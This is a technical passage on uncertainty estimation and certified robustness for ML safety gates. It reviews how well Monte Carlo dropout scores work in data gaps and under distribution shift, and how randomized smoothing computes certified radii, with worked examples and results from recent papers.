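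The zero probability does not by itself rule out using the score in a gate. A deep ensemble of five networks also puts all its probability on a few functions, and its disagreement is still a useful score. A stronger objection is that training fits only one of the 1,024 functions, and the others come from deleting terms from it. The exact posterior in this example has a single peak, while dropout produces many separate peaks whose positions depend on the deletions. The data also don't change the probability of each mask, unless training also learns the dropout rate. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore interpret dropout as a change to the model itself. In their interpretation, dropout adds a prior that favours weights of zero, then draws the zeros from that prior without updating it.

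Hron et al. (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout*, propose replacing the KL divergence with the quasi-KL divergence. They show that justifications of dropout based on adding noise to the distribution, such as Gal and Ghahramani's argument that gives each point a tiny Gaussian width, lead to this measure in the limit. Dropout training may therefore have a sound mathematical purpose that differs from the one in the original derivation.

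A safety gate does not need an exact posterior if the dropout score ranks wrong outputs as more uncertain than correct ones, even on inputs unlike the training data.

### Gaps in the training data

In a shallow network, dropout cannot make the uncertainty peak in a gap between two groups of training data. Foong and colleagues identified this limit, and a short calculation shows why it holds. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on those units only. Its output is

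f(x) = c + Σᵢ (zᵢ/p) aᵢ hᵢ(x), with hᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Here hᵢ is the output of hidden unit *i*, wᵢ and bᵢ are its weights and bias, aᵢ is its weight in the final sum, and *c* is a constant. The masks zᵢ are independent, so the variance across passes is

Var f(x) = ((1 − p)/p) Σᵢ aᵢ² hᵢ(x)²

Along any straight line, each hᵢ² is zero or curves upwards, so their sum is convex. The variance at a point between two inputs therefore cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

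Training also keeps the variance low at the training inputs, because it minimizes the expected squared error of a random pass, which equals the squared error of the average output plus the variance. Suppose engineers train a network to correct a sensor's distance readings, using readings of 5 to 10 metres and 20 to 25 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres at a reading of 10 metres and 0.4 metres at a reading of 20, it cannot exceed 0.4 metres at 15, where the network has no training data. The formula allows the spread to grow beyond the outermost data, because the outputs of active ReLU units keep growing with distance. Gal and Ghahramani saw this growth in their carbon dioxide experiment.

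A second hidden layer removes the mathematical obstacle to high uncertainty in the gap. Units in the first layer can combine to make a unit in the second layer active only inside the gap, so dropping that unit would change the output only there. Two such units with opposite output weights would cancel in the average prediction but still increase the spread of predictions. However, the loss measures errors only at the training inputs, so minimizing it does not favor this arrangement, and weight decay discourages it.

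*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) reports a related problem with dropout on 20 noisy data points, with no data for inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. In that gap, the average dropout prediction went far outside the range of the data. Where there were data, the predictions had almost no spread. Osband and colleagues got more sensible uncertainty from bootstrapping, in which each network trains on a different random resample of the data. They tried several dropout schemes, but they show only one example and do not measure how much better the bootstrap was.

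Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested gaps in the data more systematically. They generated data from a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve and left out all inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with two Bayesian methods: a Gaussian process, which defines a probability distribution directly over functions, and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain method. Such sampling is slow but usually more accurate than variational inference.

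With 15, 50 and 150 training points, both Bayesian methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout intervals, but by similar amounts inside and outside the gap. A test with two-dimensional inputs and a hole in the training data showed the same pattern. In the hole, the dropout network made large errors, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

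Djupskås and colleagues trained networks from four sets of random starting weights, and each had a flat spread even though their mean squared errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.33. When the researchers pooled the predictions of networks with different starting weights, the spread widened in the gap and beyond the data. Most of that improvement must come from disagreement between separately trained networks, as in a deep ensemble.

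The networks were small and used one fixed dropout rate, and the comparison relies mainly on graphs. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before anyone rejects the method. The result is still a serious warning, because the networks were deep enough that the shallow-network limit did not apply, and the functions were far simpler than a camera image.

### How often dropout intervals contain the truth

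A score can rank inputs well even if its size is wrong, but an interval for the distance to an obstacle must also have the right width. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured how often prediction intervals contained the true value on nine regression datasets. They chose each network's settings by prediction error on validation data. For each test input, they made 200 dropout predictions, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5%, and used the remaining range as the 95% interval.

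These intervals contained 60% of the true values on average, and between 36% and 92% depending on the dataset. With dropout in the last layer only, they contained between 9% and 27%. For four of the datasets, the table compares dropout with an ensemble of 40 networks and with stochastic variational inference, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights. The numbers in brackets are average interval widths, measured in standard deviations of the training outputs.

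| Dataset | Dropout | Ensemble of 40 | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine quality | 36% (0.78) | 39% (0.78) | 91% (2.75) |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 39% (0.54) | 92% (0.45) | 98% (0.66) |
| Power plant | 43% (0.34) | 40% (0.25) | 96% (1.00) |
| Naval propulsion | 92% (1.16) | 80% (0.60) | 98% (1.31) |

Part of the shortfall arises because Kompa and colleagues built the intervals from only the spread of the dropout predictions and left out the noise term of the predictive variance. Suppose the dropout predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correctly express the uncertainty about the average outcome, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A 95% interval based only on the dropout predictions extends about 0.98 on either side of the mean. The true value varies around that mean with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or 1.12, so the interval contains it only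 62% of the time. Including the noise would widen the interval to 2.19 on either side and raise the coverage to 95%.

The ensemble intervals also leave out the noise, which may explain why dropout and the ensemble did about equally badly on the wine and power-plant data. Missing noise cannot explain the yacht result, because the ensemble's intervals were narrower than dropout's and still contained 92% of the true values, compared with 39% for dropout. The dropout intervals must have been in the wrong places, or wide for the wrong inputs. Adding a noise term might therefore fix some of the nine results, but not all.

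The dropout rate also matters. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, simulated data with known properties and found that dropout intervals had the right coverage only at particular rates. The rate that gave the best accuracy on new data, which engineers can find by ordinary validation, also gave correct intervals. This result may not carry over to real data, and Calvo-Pardo and colleagues stress that any valid interval must also include the noise in the data.

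### Classification and distribution shift

Dropout did much better in classification. Kompa and colleagues ranked the classes by probability and added them to a set until their total probability reached 95%. The class probabilities already reflect noise in the labels, so these sets do not have the missing-noise problem. An accurate classifier also makes the test easier to pass, because the set always includes the classifier's top class.

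The predictions came from an earlier study by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), who tested several uncertainty methods on ordinary and altered data. The altered photographs from CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet had 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of intensity. The altered digits were rotated by 15 to 180 degrees. The next table shows how often the sets contained the correct label.

| Images | Single pass | Dropout | Deep ensemble |
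|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 96.4% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 82.3% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 95.3% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 85.3% | 85.8% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits, rotated | 47.2% | 55.2% | 51.6% |

Every method fell below 95% on the altered images. The dropout sets grew, from an average of 13 labels to 88 on ImageNet, but not enough. A gate could use that growth as a warning that its inputs have changed. On corrupted ImageNet images, dropout was barely better than a single pass, while the ensemble was clearly better. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Ovadia and colleagues likewise found dropout generally weaker than deep ensembles under distribution shift, especially at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Dropout beat the ensemble on rotated digits, but it still missed the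 correct label 45% of the time, so that result doesn't make it safe.

### Correcting the size by rescaling

If the uncertainty is too high or too low, the simplest correction is to rescale it using held-out data. The standard method for classifiers is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, for example, raw outputs of 4 and 1 give a confidence of 0.82 instead of 0.95. Engineers choose the *T* that best fits the held-out labels. Rescaling doesn't change the top class, so accuracy stays the same.

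For regression, an engineer can correct the total standard deviation by multiplying it by a constant. If 95% of held-out errors are then smaller than three standard deviations, an interval of three standard deviations on either side of the prediction will contain about 95% of the true values on similar data. This correction has limited value for a gate, because doubling both the threshold and every standard deviation leaves every decision unchanged, and a spread that was flat across a gap in the training data remains flat.

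Rescaling also depends on the new data resembling the held-out data. In Kompa and colleagues' results on corrupted ImageNet images, a single pass with temperature scaling achieved 88.3%, compared with 85.8% for dropout, and took far less computation, but it was still well below 95%. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, also found that 16 networks for satellite and aerial images became increasingly overconfident as simulated cloud and other degradation were added. Neither temperature scaling nor deep ensembles corrected this. A Gaussian-process output layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues did not test dropout, so their results apply to rescaling, not to the dropout score itself.

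### When more passes do not help

Running more passes does not always fix a poor dropout score. Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, tested this with a network that recognizes human actions from the positions of body joints. They trained it on three-dimensional studio recordings of 120 actions, where its accuracy on new people was 63.2%. On two-dimensional joint positions taken from gym videos, accuracy fell to 1.6%. With 5, 10, 20 or 30 dropout passes, almost every answer the gate accepted was wrong, even when it accepted only the most confident predictions.

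The network was too inaccurate for this to be a fair test of the score. If 1.6% of answers are right and the gate accepts half of all answers, at least 96.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, even with a perfect score. With random selection, 98.4% would be wrong. With dropout on, accuracy was below 1%, so the lowest possible error rate was above 98%. Khanal and Zhou report 99.4% for dropout, so there was almost no room for improvement. A gate should not accept half of such videos.

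A fairer test is whether the score can recognize the gym videos as unfamiliar. On this test, 20 dropout passes had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the softmax confidence from one pass and 0.98 for the disagreement among three separately trained networks. Dropout did worse than the single pass despite using 20 times the computation. Khanal and Zhou argue that extra passes cannot help when the network's features for an unfamiliar movement resemble those for familiar ones. Their experiment does not prove this explanation, but extra passes can only give a more precise estimate of the spread, which was not very informative here.

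Retraining on gym data helped more than any score. Average accuracy rose to 27%, and the error rate among the most confident half of answers fell to 68%. A randomly chosen half would have had an error rate of 73%, so the score still separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly.

### When dropout tracks errors better than an ensemble

Ensembles do not always outperform dropout. Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, studied networks that estimate how much a treatment would change one person's outcome. A twin network has a shared first part, the encoder, and two output parts, the heads. One head predicts the outcome with treatment, the other predicts it without, and the difference is the estimated effect. Doyle used artificial data, so the true effects were known. Each dropout estimate used 1,000 passes at a dropout rate of 0.2, and the ensemble had five networks.

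The table gives the rank correlation between each method's variance and the size of its error. A value of 1 means the variance ranks the errors perfectly, and 0 means it is no use for ranking them.

| Distribution shift | Dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Under strong shift, the ensemble was far better. Doyle suggests that its networks had learned different functions where data were scarce, so their disagreement was informative. Under moderate and mild shift, the networks probably converged on nearly the same function and made the same mistakes, while dropout still produced some variation. A score with a correlation of 0.2 to 0.45 is useful for ranking, but a gate based on it would let many errors through. Each condition used a different artificial function, so differences in shift strength may not fully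 explain the reversal.

Doyle then switched dropout on in one part of the network at a time. Under strong shift, the correlation with error was 0.53 for dropout in the encoder alone and −0.05 for dropout in the heads alone, so the overall variance mixed a useful signal with an uninformative one. Under mild shift, both parts were somewhat informative, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.33. The test takes little compute and can be run on any network with dropout in several places. The strong-shift result shows the risk of restricting dropout to the final layers to save time.

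The intervals were the wrong size here as well, with calibration errors of 0.104 under strong shift and 0.130 under mild shift. A conformal adjustment, which resizes intervals using held-out data, reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022. The variance can still fail to identify unfamiliar inputs even when the adjusted intervals are well calibrated. On real records of twins, Doyle reports AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.62 for identifying such inputs, although the variance correlated strongly with the size of the errors.

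### Four tests before using the score

Because results vary so much between networks and datasets, engineers have to test the score on their own system. They first need to confirm that the network stays accurate with dropout on, since some language models did not. Four further tests then cover most of the failures above.

1. Gap test. Remove one recognizable part of the training data, such as all frames taken at dusk, and train the network without it. Scores for the missing part should be clearly higher than scores for ordinary test data. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, provide a ready-made example in which a network trains on images of 1 to 50 or 150 to 200 cells and then has to count any number from 1 to 200. Repeat the test with several sets of starting weights, and include a small deep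 ensemble to see whether another method can detect the gap.

2. Shift test. Add fog, blur or sensor noise in steps, keep the threshold fixed, and record the acceptance rate and the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Run the softmax confidence from a single pass through the same test. If the network's accuracy is *c* and the gate accepts a share *a* of the answers, a random score leaves an error rate of 1 − c, and a perfect score leaves 1 − c/a, or zero if *c* is larger than *a*. Comparing the result with these two limits separates a bad score from a network that is simply too inaccurate to use.

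3. Coverage test. For a network that outputs a number, build intervals that include observation noise and count how many true values they contain. With 1,000 independent held-out cases, a correct 95% interval should contain about 950, and chance alone will usually keep the count between 936 and 964. Report the average width as well, because very wide intervals can pass easily. Then repeat the count on the data from the gap and shift tests. Gustafsson and colleagues compared ten regression methods that were well calibrated on ordinary data, and all ten became badly overconfident on many of the shifted datasets.

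4. Rate sensitivity. Train the network at several dropout rates, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and check whether the same inputs still get the highest scores. Then train it on a quarter, a half and all of the data. The epistemic score should fall as the data increase. If it stays the same at a fixed rate, tune or learn the rate separately for each amount of data and repeat the test. If the ranking changes sharply between rates that give similar accuracy, the score depends too much on an arbitrary setting to control a gate.

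## Computing a certified radius with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing computes a certified radius from the vote share on noisy copies of an input. A gate can then accept only answers whose radius reaches a chosen minimum.

### The smoothed model and its radius

Let *f* be the base model and *x* the input, a list of numbers such as pixel values. The smoothed model *g* returns the class that *f* is most likely to choose after random noise ε is added to *x*:

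g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that every number in *x* gets its own independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The engineer chooses σ, the noise level. Let pA be the probability that *f* picks the leading class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it picks the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for x + δ as for *x* whenever the change δ is shorter than

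R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of δ, written ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.28) is 0.90, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the leading class has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0.1. Then R is 0.25 × (0.52 + 1.28), or 0.45. The other classes together have a probability of 1 − pA, so pB cannot be larger than that. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives the simpler formula

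R = σ Φ⁻¹(pA)

which needs only one probability. In the example it gives 0.26. The simpler formula loses nothing when there are two classes, but it is too cautious when several classes share the remaining votes. It also gives no radius at all if the leading class has less than half the votes.

For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.5 is enough to change 1,000 pixel values by about 4 of the usual 255 brightness levels each. The noise is far larger. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this noise drowns out the small deliberate change.

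### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on *x*. An attacker who adds δ to the input moves the whole cloud by δ. With two classes, the certified radius depends on how many votes the leading class can lose when the cloud moves.

The answer depends on the shape of the region where *f* chooses that class, and nobody knows this shape for a large network. Cohen and colleagues therefore looked for the worst shape consistent with pA. It is a half-space, which has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the leading class on the side that the cloud is leaving. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from *x*. After the move, the leading class still has a share of

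Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the boundary is 0.64 away. At worst, a change of length 0.3 lowers the leading class's share of the votes to 75%, and a change of length 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where the classes tie. Any other boundary shape leaves the leading class with at least as many votes, so the radius is valid for any base model, whatever its architecture or training.

A second argument leads to the general formula. When the input changes by δ, the transformed shares Φ⁻¹(pA) and Φ⁻¹(pB) each change by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so the gap between them shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ. They can therefore meet only if ‖δ‖ is at least σ/2 times the original gap, which is R.

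Nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the base model might have the worst-case decision boundary. Most networks are probably robust somewhat beyond the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier on ImageNet and changed its prediction for 17% of certified images within 1.5 times the radius, and for 53% within twice the radius.

### The certification algorithm

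The exact value of pA is out of reach for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Fix the noise level σ, the number of copies *n* and the error probability α. They normally used n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.
2. Run the base model on a small batch of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as the candidate.
3. Set those votes aside. Run *n* new noisy copies and count how many vote for the candidate. Call this count *k*.
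4. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on pA from *k* and *n*.
5. If the bound is above 0.5, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 uses new copies because the candidate may have won the first batch partly by chance. Counting the same votes again would bias the estimate upward.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of pA at which a count of *k* or more has probability α. If the true pA were lower, such a high count would be even less likely. When all *n* copies agree, the bound is α^(1/n), the solution of pⁿ = α. The procedure returns an invalid radius with probability at most α.

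Step 5 already acts as a safety gate, since it rejects an input by abstaining. The table shows its results for the four invented camera frames introduced at the start, with σ = 0.5, α = 0.001 and 100 noisy copies of each frame for the count.

| Frame | "Clear" votes | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road in daylight | 100 | 0.933 | "Clear", radius 0.75 |
| Snowdrift across the lane | 98 | 0.893 | "Clear", radius 0.62 |
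| Grey box on wet asphalt at dusk | 60 | 0.44 | Abstain |
| White roof of an overturned truck | 100 | 0.933 | "Clear", radius 0.75 |

The snowdrift and the truck pass because, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out, a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

Whether the gate rejects the grey box depends on the number of copies. If the network classified 60,000 of 100,000 copies as "clear", the lower bound would be 0.595 and the algorithm would return "clear" with a radius of 0.12. With the same proportion of "clear" results, about 250 copies would be enough for a positive radius. A gate that relies on abstention alone therefore becomes more permissive as the engineer samples more copies. Requiring a minimum radius, such as 0.5, avoids this.

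A system that needs the smoothed model's answer but not a radius can use a test that requires less computation. The test compares the counts of the two leading classes and abstains if a difference that large could easily arise by chance. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' test took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, labeled 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate by moving an input to a point where two classes nearly tie, so the fallback has to be safe even when it is used often.

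The algorithm uses the simpler radius formula, which ignores how the other classes split their votes. The general formula requires an upper bound for every rival class, and the standard correction divides α among all the classes (1,000 for ImageNet). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a less conservative interval that typically corrects for only three to five classes, which gives larger radii from the same votes.

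### How many copies a radius needs

A finite number of noisy copies can certify only a finite radius, even if the base model gives the same answer everywhere. The next table shows the largest possible radius for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on pA | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

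A gate that requires a radius of 1.0 but runs only 100 copies will therefore reject every input. Reaching a radius of 2.0 would take about 218,000 copies.

A few dissenting votes can shrink the radius considerably. If 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.976 and the radius falls from 1.23 to 0.99. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, the radius is 1.145. More copies would hardly increase it, because a true vote share of 99% limits the radius to 1.16. Very large samples are worthwhile mainly for inputs on which the base model almost never changes its answer.

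*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method that needs no random sampling, raises two objections to smoothing. The first is that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes significantly more copies. The second is that smoothing needs thousands of forward passes per image. When all copies agree, however, doubling their number lowers the error probability from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius, which weakens the first objection. The engineer can also reach one in a million with the original 100,000 copies by accepting a radius of 1.82 instead of 1.91. Even that small chance of error may be unacceptable in some applications. The second objection is much harder to answer, since certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds.

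### Choosing the noise level

The radius is proportional to σ, so doubling the noise doubles the radius if the vote share stays the same. It rarely does, because more noise hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed model labels correctly with a radius of at least *r*. On ImageNet, they got these results:

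| Required radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy with no required radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper also lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for a radius of 2.0. This looks like a mistake, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies at this noise level is 1.91.

When choosing σ, the engineer should start from the radius the gate requires. At α = 0.001, the largest possible radius is 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.2σ with 10,000. A gate that requires a radius of 1.0 and can run 1,000 copies needs σ above 0.41, and in practice well above it, because the copies will not all agree. The engineer can then compare a few values of σ on validation images. Larger images allow a larger σ, because people and networks can recognize a high-resolution image through more noise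 than a small one.

### Preparing the base model for noise

The theorem holds for any base model, but a model trained without noise will usually get a tiny radius or none. A noisy image lies far from every image in ordinary training data, so the network may label it almost at random. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with σ = 0.5 and ordinary training, smoothing correctly labelled and certified only 0.4% of ImageNet images at any radius above zero. Training with noise raised this to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, it raised the share from 8.4% to 63.4%.

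Cohen and colleagues therefore added noise with the same σ to the training images. This requires retraining the network for each noise level and tends to lower accuracy on clean images.

The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier. Together they count as the base model, so the theorem applies unchanged. According to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), a denoiser from 2020 reached a certified accuracy of only 33% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The 2022 paper replaced it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. Its ImageNet system combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, neither trained for smoothing.

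*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested this combination with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies. Certified accuracy was 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0, compared with 49% and 37% in 2019. A lower σ might do even better at radius 0.5, but the paper's ImageNet comparison did not include one.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that extra unguided steps add their own randomness and lower accuracy on clean images. A denoiser also adds computation to each of the thousands of passes. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) avoids this by training one network to produce consistent features from noisy images. Certification took 53 seconds per image, compared with 80 seconds for classical smoothing, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was higher than with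 the diffusion methods tested.

The main alternative to randomized smoothing is the Lipschitz-bounded network, which limits how quickly its scores can change with the input. Its certified radius is computed from the gap between the two highest scores in a single pass, with no error probability. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names these networks and randomized smoothing as the two leading approaches for changes measured by Euclidean length. Smoothing still appears to be more accurate on ImageNet. At the small radius of 0.14, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the largest version of *LipNeXt*, a Lipschitz-bounded network, and 56.1% for a smoothed network with 2,000 noisy copies of each input. The networks also differ in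 design, so the certification method alone does not explain the difference in accuracy.

### Different noise for different inputs

The best noise level σ varies between images, because heavy noise may leave a large, clear object recognizable while hiding a small one. But an engineer cannot simply pick the best σ for each input, because the theorem applies only to votes cast under the same noise. If a small change to the input also switched σ from 0.5 to 1.0, the engineer could infer nothing about the new votes from the old ones.

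Sun and colleagues solve this with two rounds of smoothing. In the first, a majority vote of a separate network's outputs selects σ, and the usual algorithm gives a radius within which that choice stays the same. In the second, the classifier is smoothed with the chosen σ, which gives a second radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two. The error probabilities add up, so each round gets half of α, which barely reduces the classifier's radius. With σ = 1, 100,000 copies and 99% agreement, it falls from 2.290 to 2.288. Sun and colleagues also formalized all their theorems and proofs in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An engineer still has to make sure that the deployed software follows the mathematics.

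The practical benefit depends on how the gate uses the radius. The next table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, with 10,000 copies. All three systems use the diffusion denoiser, and the input-dependent one also has a fine-tuned classifier.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for every image | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 for every image | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
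| σ chosen for each image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues emphasize gains of 9% to 17% over an earlier input-dependent method at the middle radii. Compared with a fixed σ of 0.5, their system is slightly worse up to radius 1.5, but it also certifies some images at 2.0. A gate with one required radius would do better with a fixed σ chosen for that radius. Their system is more useful when the required radius varies, for example with a vehicle's speed.

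It also takes more computation. Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1 in the CIFAR-10 test. For ImageNet, finding the best σ for each training image took 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin and colleagues try to remove the repeated passes. Their method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network once on the clean input and calculates how quickly its internal features change as each input value changes. It then treats the network as linear around that input, so that input noise produces normally distributed class scores. The method converts these into a Dirichlet distribution, from which it draws random sets of class probabilities. Drawing 100,000 sets takes little time because the network does not run again. The method counts the sets in which the predicted class has the highest probability and uses this count in the usual Clopper-Pearson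 bound and radius formula.

This reduced the time per image on ImageNet from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it reduced the time for a compact CIFAR-10 network from 691 to 1.4 seconds.

Lin and colleagues' own figures contradict their description of the result as a formal guarantee. The Clopper-Pearson bound covers the random error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that the last step of the approximation is accurate when the scores vary little under noise, but the radius does not account for the remaining error. The linear assumption is also doubtful at σ = 0.5, where the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

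The formula's error can be large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, real noisy copies gave the correct class a certified majority on 8.4% of images, while the formula reported one on 85.4%. If both figures describe the same network and images, then for at least 77% of images the formula reported a majority that 100,000 real copies did not confirm. A gate could still use the formula's number as a score that takes little compute, if tests show that it ranks outputs well, but should not treat it as a certified radius.

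### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues also reduce the computation required, but they acknowledge a trade-off. Their proxy certificate replaces the long certification run with a quick check on one noisy copy of the input. The input passes if the network's score for the predicted class is above a threshold.

The threshold is set using 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive. Each image is tested with the full smoothing certificate, and those that fail are the ones whose answer an attacker might be able to change. The threshold is the lowest at which the quick check rarely approves such an image. The guarantee is that, on average, at most a share α = 5% of future inputs will have an answer that the attacker has changed and still pass the check. This α limits the rate of false approvals, not the error in one certificate.

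The attacker can also influence the quick check, so calibration has to aim below 5%. With Gaussian noise, the target is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

where *r* is the required radius. For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at radius 0.5 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. The method also adds one imaginary failure to the calibration set as a safety margin, which alone amounts to 0.2% with 500 images. A radius of 0.75 is therefore out of reach unless the engineer uses far more images or runs many noisy copies of each one during calibration.

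On ImageNet at radius 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 passes each, while the proxy approved 56% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to choose the label. At radius 0.5, full smoothing certified 55% and the proxy approved 29%. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejected an image raised the approved share at radius 0.14 to 72%, but took an average of 829 passes per image.

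Full smoothing gives a guarantee for each input, whereas the proxy's guarantee holds only on average across inputs. A rare class or an unusual scene can have a much higher error rate, and a shift in the clean inputs can invalidate the calibration. The 5% also refers to all inputs, so if the gate approves 56% of them, up to 9% of the approved ones could have a changed answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate such errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate. In a safety gate, using the proxy to decide when to run the full certificate is better than letting it make the final decision.

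### Models with several valid predictions

Voting works for a classifier, but many robots and vehicles use networks that output positions or control commands. Smoothing usually averages these outputs, which can be dangerous when there are several good outputs. If a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average of the two commands may steer it straight into the obstacle.

*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen et al., 2026) keeps alternative predictions separate. The method runs the network on noisy copies of the input and groups similar outputs into clusters. Within each cluster, it discards the extreme values and averages the rest. The smoothed model then returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the size of its cluster.

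The certificate uses a box drawn around most of the outputs in each cluster. Fresh noisy copies of the input give bounds on how often outputs fall into each box and each cluster. The half-space argument then bounds how much these probabilities can change when an attacker moves the input by up to *r*. This gives a minimum probability that the smoothed output lands in one of the boxes.

In a simulated flight past obstacles, the original controller crashed in 36 of 100 runs. Smoothing with a single average raised the number of crashes to 41, and clustered smoothing lowered it to 10. Clustered smoothing therefore led to 76% fewer crashes than single-average smoothing in this example, while the paper's summary gives a reduction of 90%.

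Figueiredo and colleagues also tested a gate that let a car drive on at a junction only if the predicted probability that an oncoming driver would wait was above 95%. In 200 situations recorded in a driving simulator, the car and the other driver both went 16.5% of the time with the trimmed average, 7.5% with the plain average and 2.5% with clustered smoothing. They attribute the improvement to greater caution, so part of it may come from the gate letting the car drive on less often.

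This guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of one fixed answer, because an attack within the radius may still switch the drone from the left path to the right one. The certificate also does not show that either box is free of obstacles, so a gate would have to check every box against the map before accepting the command. The certificate covers one command at a time, not a whole flight. Each additional cluster can lower the guaranteed probability, and the method requires clusters that separate boxes can enclose.

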